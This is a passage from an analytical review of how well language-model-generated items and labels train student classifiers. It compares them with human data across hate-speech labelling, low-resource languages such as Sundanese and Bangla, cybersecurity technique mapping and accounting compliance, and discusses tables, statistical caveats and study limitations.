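Under both versions, GPT-5.2's labels at scale kept their lead on the same three students and stayed behind on german-bert. Qwen3.5's labels had only matched human labels under the majority vote, but here they beat them on all four students, by 0.2 to 2.8 points in the simpler version and by 0.5 to 4.1 in the other. This gives some support to the abstract's claim about Qwen3.5, but the simpler version is lenient towards over-flagging. A comment that none of three workers flagged still gets q = 1/5, so a student that flags it gets a fifth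 of the credit for a correct answer. The students trained on Qwen3.5's labels had the most false alarms, about three for every hostile comment they missed, and gained the most from this leniency.

To check the gold set, an expert answered the two questions for 120 of its comments without seeing the workers' labels. The expert agreed with the workers' majority on 88.3% of the comments (a kappa of 0.73). Agreement was 96.3% where the workers had been unanimous and 71.8% where they had split. The expert agreed with Qwen3.5 on only 75.8%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements, Qwen3.5 had flagged a comment that the expert considered harmless, often because it assumed a reference to immigrants that the text didn't contain or mistook a restrictive view of immigration for contempt. This is good evidence that Qwen3.5 flags more comments than the guidelines call for, and that the workers had understood the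 guidelines. The team reports no such comparison for GPT-5.2, whose labels gave the best scores.

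## Smaller languages and specialist fields

Most of the comparisons so far used English, German or Japanese, and tasks that an ordinary reader could do. A teacher model has seen far less text in Welsh or Sundanese, and may know less about accounting rules than a specialist does. Generated items still trained useful classifiers in smaller languages, but human-written items did better once there were more than about a hundred. Questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in Sundanese often contained language errors. In specialist fields, model labels trained a search tool about as well as human labels did, but adding them did not improve classifiers already trained on expert labels.

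### Classification in eleven languages

In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write training items for four tasks, which were classifying text by sentiment, by topic (seven topics), by type of request to a virtual assistant (ten types) and by whether it was sarcastic. They tested sarcasm only in English and the other three tasks in 11 languages. They classed Azerbaijani, Romanian, Slovenian, Telugu and Welsh as low-resource, meaning relatively little text and labelled data exists for them, Hebrew, Indonesian, Swahili and Thai as medium-resource, and English and German as high-resource.

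Each prompt included ten human examples, and the team collected up to 200 items per label. The teacher reviewed its own output and rejected faulty items, such as those in the wrong language. The team then used the items to fine-tune XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. It also used them with three small instruction-tuned models, both as worked examples in prompts and as fine-tuning data. It repeated every experiment 20 times.

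The table shows how far the students beat the teacher's own zero-shot accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over all tasks except sarcasm.

| Use of the generated items | Low-resource languages | High-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning XLM-RoBERTa | 13 | 5–6 |
| Examples in the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 11 |

On average, 50 items were enough for a student to beat the teacher, though XLM-RoBERTa needed 100 to 150 to do so reliably in English and German. The task mattered as much as the language. On assistant requests, students outscored the teacher by up to 40 points in low-resource languages and 30 in high-resource ones. On sentiment, XLM-RoBERTa never beat the teacher. It scored about 5 points lower in high-resource languages and came close in low-resource ones only with all 400 items.

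### How a student can beat its teacher

A student model trained on its teacher's output can outscore the teacher because writing an item and labelling one are different tasks. The teacher here also had more information when writing. It got ten human examples and a description of the label, based on human examples, to write each assistant request. It got only a list of ten label names, including "calendar remove" and "datetime convert", to classify one. The student received the extra information through the generated items.

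Fixing the label in advance also removes any habit the teacher has of overusing certain labels. If a team generates the same number of items for every label, a student that learns well from them estimates

P(label | text) = P(text | label) / (sum of P(text | label) over all labels)

where P(text | label) is the chance that the teacher writes this text when asked for that label. Suppose that the teacher, as a classifier, answers "alarm query" to any Welsh request that mentions a time. When it writes items, a question about the time in Tokyo might still be 20 times as likely under "datetime convert" as under "alarm query". Ignoring the other labels, the student will give "datetime convert" a probability of 20/21, or 95%, whatever the teacher would have answered. GPT-3 showed a similar split in Ding and colleagues' test with 64 relations, where its written sentences trained a far better student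 than its labels did.

The sentiment results fit this explanation, since "positive" and "negative" need no description or examples.

Pecher and colleagues did not give the teacher human examples when it classified. The small models nearly always did best with two examples per label, so the experiment would have needed few examples, and the teacher might have come much closer to the small models' performance. The title's claim that these models are better as generators than as classifiers therefore goes further than the evidence. The argument from computing time is stronger. A full run took 15 hours on a graphics processor with the teacher and ten minutes with XLM-RoBERTa, including its training.

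### Where more generated items stop helping

Generated data had a harder time matching human data than matching the teacher's zero-shot score. Fine-tuning on generated items worked about as well as fine-tuning on human ones up to about 100 items, after which performance with generated items levelled off. At 400 items, human data led by up to 10 points in low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5 in high-resource ones.

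The gap was smaller when the items served as examples in a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, human examples were better than generated ones by about 4 points in low- and medium-resource languages and 2 in high-resource ones. For Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the difference was at most 2 points. These two models also gained less from generated examples than Llama did, so the quality of the examples could affect their results less. A prompt with two examples per label also leaves little room for repetition. In fine-tuning, low variety probably contributed to the levelling off, and the team had made no special effort to vary the items.

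The reported averages include failed training runs, in which the fine-tuned student ended up less accurate than random guessing. These failures happened more often with generated items. If a successful student gets 80% of assistant requests right and a failed one gets 10%, three failures in 20 runs lower the average by 10.5 points, about as much as the largest gap between human and generated data. A team that trains one student would discard a failed run, so it might lose less accuracy by using generated items than the averages suggest.

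The training settings may also have distorted the curves. In some language groups, accuracy fell between 150 and 200 items, where the team doubled the batch size (the number of items processed before each model update) from 16 to 32.

On English sarcasm, XLM-RoBERTa beat the teacher by 12 points of macro-F1, but additional items barely helped, whether people or the teacher wrote them. Human-written items were better by up to 4 points. The choice of items could change the small instruction-tuned models' scores by up to 20 points, so one can conclude very little from a single run on this task.

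An experiment with English and Urdu suggests that larger generated sets can recover some of the accuracy lost by replacing human data. *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Low-Resource Discourse Classification* (2026) concerns discourse relations, such as whether one statement gives the cause of another. Four models generated the training data, using English examples as patterns. With equal amounts of data, student models trained on generated items performed worse than those trained on human items. Using all the generated items raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points but did not close the gap. Those students also trained for more steps, which may account for part of the gain. The models that generated the best English data did not generate the best Urdu data, so a team should compare models in the language it needs.

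### Labelling hate speech in Bangla

Bangla has more than 200 million speakers but few labelled datasets. For *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) collected 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them harmless. Three graduate students voted on the correct label for each comment: harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful. The team then had 17 models label the comments. The newest were from around the start of 2025, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

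The main test measured bias by giving the model an identity in one prompt, such as a female annotator, and reversing it in another ("not female"). The comment and the possible labels stayed the same, so a change of label could come only from the identity or from randomness. The table shows how often the labels changed and, for the "female" prompt, Cohen's kappa for agreement with the human labels.

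| Model | Changed, female or not | Changed, journalist or not | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.7% | 31.5% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.4% | 6.5% | 0.59 |
| o1 | 6.6% | 5.0% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.9% | 1.5% | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.14 |

The smaller models often changed their labels less than the larger ones, but this did not make them accurate. Mistral 7B hardly ever changed its labels, and its agreement with people was little better than chance. A team labeling data has no reason to assign the model an identity, so it can avoid this problem. The test is still informative, because a model that labels a comment by its content should not change the label when the prompt mentions journalists.

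Prompt wording had a larger effect. Hasan and colleagues tested four prompts on the comments about gender. Mixtral, another open model, had an F1 of 0.38 with a one-line instruction, 0.65 with a description of the goal in several sentences, 0.30 with a list of instructions, and 0.25 with instructions and worked examples. For 13 of the 17 models, the prompt with examples gave a lower F1 than the description of the goal. The bias measurements also varied with the prompt, and Qwen's labels changed between "female" and "not female" in 1% to 12% of cases.

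Hasan and colleagues conclude that no model was reliable enough to replace people, partly because most scored below 0.5 in F1. This seems too harsh for the better models. Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.75, so it must have labelled most comments correctly, and its F1 of 0.44 probably reflects a few labels that it nearly always got wrong. The categories also overlap, since a threat is both violent and offensive. When the team cut the labels from six to two, all six small models it tried scored between 0.94 and 0.99 in F1. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the categories rather than the language. Applying the same labels to English comments would have tested this, but the study covers only Bangla.

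The models' explanations for their labels did not help in finding the errors. GPT-3.5's explanations closely resembled the human annotators' (BERTScore 0.94), even though its labels were often wrong.

### Questions about life in Indonesia

Writing questions requires a better command of a language than choosing a label does. In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) compared human and machine writers in Indonesian, the national language, and Sundanese, a regional language with 34 million speakers. They listed 750 concepts about food, places, culture, history and everyday activities. Twelve native speakers wrote roughly 1,500 multiple-choice questions in each language, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions about the same concepts.

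The team checked samples of 300 generated questions and counted even small mistakes as errors.

| Result of the check | Indonesian | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|
| Question without errors | 68.7% | 51.0% |
| Unnatural wording | 11.3% | 18.0% |
| Wrong language | 0% | 6.7% |
| Problem with the context | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Typing or punctuation error | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Answer options without errors | 93.0% | 58.7% |
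| Answer options in the wrong language | 0% | 31.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo's weak command of Sundanese caused much of the difference. It slipped into Indonesian in nearly a third of the sets of answer options, and its sentences were less fluent. If errors in questions and options were independent, only 30% of the Sundanese items would be free of both, compared with 64% of the Indonesian ones. The true figures are probably higher, because errors tend to occur together.

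GPT-4 Turbo's questions also lacked local detail, even when its Indonesian was fluent. Given the concept of crackers, people asked about a local kind, *kerupuk rambak*, while GPT-4 Turbo asked what crackers are usually made of, a question that would suit almost any country. Putri and colleagues also counted 8,596 different words in the human questions and 6,677 in the generated ones. However, the human set had about a third more questions, which could explain much of that difference.

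Some of the missing knowledge was present in the model but hard to bring out. On a sample of 100 human-written Indonesian questions, GPT-4 Turbo answered 75% correctly when it had to supply the answer itself and about 90% when it could choose from five options. Random guessing on the questions it missed would have raised its score only to 80%, so the model seems to have contained some local facts that it left out of its own answers. Most of its wrong answers were too general for Indonesia. A prompt that supplies local facts or asks for regional detail might help with these, but it cannot bring out facts that are absent from the model. Those have to come from documents or from people who live there.

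The two weaknesses need different fixes. A program can catch most items in the wrong language, and a native speaker can correct clumsy sentences without having to invent new content. Neither check would remove the question about cracker ingredients, because it contains no errors.

Adapting English questions worked much worse in Sundanese. The team had GPT-4 Turbo replace concepts that were foreign to Indonesia, such as changing "snow" to volcanic ashfall, and then machine-translated the Indonesian results into Sundanese. Only 15% of the translated questions were free of errors. Asking the model for questions directly in the target language is better, but people still had to choose the concepts, much as they chose the passages for GPT-3.5 in the Japanese experiment.

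Putri and colleagues did not train a student model on either set, but they found that other models generally answered the generated questions more accurately than the human-written ones. A test made of generated questions would therefore overstate a system's knowledge of Indonesia.

Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025), in *Culturally-Nuanced Story Generation for Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*, trained student models on short stories in Javanese and Sundanese. They included cultural cues in the prompts used to generate stories. Human judges rated the generated stories as true to the culture as those by native writers, but less coherent and less correct. The cues may therefore make up for some missing local detail. Student models trained on the generated stories did better than those trained on machine translations or on human-written Indonesian data. Because the human-written data was not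 in Javanese or Sundanese, native writers of those languages might still produce better training stories than the model did.

### Adding model labels to expert labels

The usual problem in specialist fields is that expert labels are few and expensive to add. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) tested whether model labels can extend a small expert-labelled set. The student model, RoBERTa-base, reads the description of a software flaw and suggests which one or more of 57 types of attack technique it relates to. Analysts at MITRE, an American research organisation, had labelled 1,207 flaws by hand.

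The teacher was Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters. Its labels scored an F1 of only 0.39 against the experts' labels, about the same as the trained student's 0.41. More labels might still have helped, because many techniques had only a handful of examples. The table shows averages over five training runs. The second column gives the share of the experts' techniques that appeared among the student's top five suggestions. The third gives F1 with all decisions pooled, so common techniques affect it most.

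| Training data | In top five | Pooled F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 972 expert-labelled flaws | 0.673 | 0.410 | 0.177 |
| The same, plus 297 model-labelled | 0.655 | 0.404 | 0.169 |
| The same, plus 984 model-labelled | 0.651 | 0.427 | 0.151 |

Doubling the training set with model labels brought no reliable benefit and lowered macro-F1, which depends heavily on rare techniques. Adding expert labels did improve results. With 243 expert-labelled flaws, the share in the top five was 0.556 and macro-F1 was 0.114. Both rose steadily as the set grew to 972 flaws, without levelling off.

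Missing labels could explain why macro-F1 fell while the order of suggestions changed little. Qwen3.5 found only 36% of the techniques that the experts had listed. Each one it missed became a training example in which the technique supposedly did not apply. Suppose that a technique applies to a fraction p of flaws of some kind. If half the training labels come from experts and half from Qwen3.5, and false alarms are ignored, the student sees the technique marked in a fraction

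q = ½p + ½ × 0.36p = 0.68p

A student that suggests any technique it assigns a probability above one half will now suggest one only if p is above 0.74. The ranking of techniques stays the same if Qwen3.5 misses all of them equally often. But it probably missed rare techniques more often, and the training procedure gave them extra weight, so the formula is only approximate.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy reached this result after two misleading ones. A single training run suggested that the 297 model-labelled items lowered the share in the top five by 5 points. Averages over five runs then suggested a gain of 3 points, but a repetition showed that the expert-only students in that comparison had scored low by chance. In these early experiments, they had used the test set, which contained only 119 usable flaws, to choose the best of 40 training rounds. Three runs with identical data and settings scored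 0.636, 0.683 and 0.685. The table comes from later runs, in which they used separate data to choose the round.

A small sample also made the teacher look better than it was. Its F1 against the experts was 0.465 on the first 30 flaws and 0.392 on all 121 in the test set. Thirty labels are too few to decide whether a teacher is good enough.

### Agreement among models as a filter

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used one teacher and kept nearly all its labels. A stricter method is to ask several models and keep only the items on which they agree. If three models each choose the right one of three labels with probability a, and their mistakes are independent and evenly spread, then the accuracy of the unanimous labels is

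a³ / (a³ + (1 − a)³ / 4)

With a = 0.7, this gives 98% accuracy, provided the models' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that all three models make the same mistake on 5% of items, while the formula holds for the rest. The filter removes most of the independent mistakes but keeps all the shared ones. Because it keeps only about a third of the other items, shared mistakes rise to 13% of the items kept, and accuracy falls to 85%.

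In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues applied such a filter to 20,000 pairs, each made up of an international accounting rule and a passage from a company's accounts. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labeled the passage as complying with the rule, not complying, or unrelated to it. All three models agreed on 56% of the pairs. Labeling a pair with all three cost at least 0.3 cents.

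The team used 4,930 of the unanimous pairs to train a retriever, a model that searches for passages relevant to a rule. It performed about as well as one trained on 1,616 human-labelled pairs, but the test covered only 25 rules that were absent from the training data. On these, machine labels led by 48% to 32%, a difference of four rules. With the same type of retriever, human labels led by two rules when only the top five passages counted.

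There were also three times as many machine pairs as human pairs, and the human pairs were probably harder because they all came from items on which the models had disagreed. Nobody checked the models' unanimous labels against human judgement, so their accuracy is unknown.

Agreement may have helped, but the retriever's task also tolerated more errors. The retriever only had to learn that a rule applied to a passage, so the team combined "complied" and "failed to comply" into one group of relevant pairs, and a model that confused the two did no harm. The student in the software experiment had to choose among 57 techniques, and every omission counted against it.

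A second experiment on the accounting data also suggests that agreement between models was not decisive. The team trained a classifier on the 8,837 human-labelled pairs, then added all 11,161 pairs that the models had labelled unanimously. Weighted F1 (an average in which common labels count for more) rose only from 0.808 to 0.810. Model labels had also added almost nothing for the software flaws, where there were already nearly a thousand human labels. However, the accounting test contained only pairs on which the models had disagreed, so adding the easier unanimous pairs was unlikely to help much. To isolate the effect of agreement, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy would have to label their flaws with several models, then train one student model on the unanimous labels and another on an equal number of unfiltered ones.

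The filter also reduces the share of passages that complied with a rule, which made up 10.3% of the human-labelled pairs but only 4.9% of the unanimous ones. A team that trains only on unanimous pairs may therefore lose many examples of the rare class it wants to find.

Both experiments compare models with specialists rather than ordinary crowd workers. MITRE used its own analysts, and the accounting labels came from three junior analysts supervised by two senior ones. Even so, the junior analysts agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.39) on a sample of the disputed pairs. Crowd workers without accounting training would probably have done worse, so a model might replace them more easily than it replaces these specialists.

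When models disagree, a majority vote can be worse than the best model alone. GPT-4.1 labeled 95.5% of the disputed accounting pairs "failed to comply". Majority voting scored 0.671 in weighted F1, below Gemini's 0.713. The classifier trained on human labels did better than either because it could learn from the text when to reject a model's label.

*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (2026) reports a similar problem across languages. Several models labelled about 240,000 web texts for hateful language, none of them in Spanish. When the researchers averaged the models' answers or took a vote, student models trained on the results scored 10 to 11 points lower in F1 on Spanish than those trained on human labels. When they used a learned method to weight the answers, the student models scored 1.6 points higher than those trained on human labels. In Vietnamese, which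 made up under 3% of the texts, student models scored slightly lower with all three methods than with human labels.
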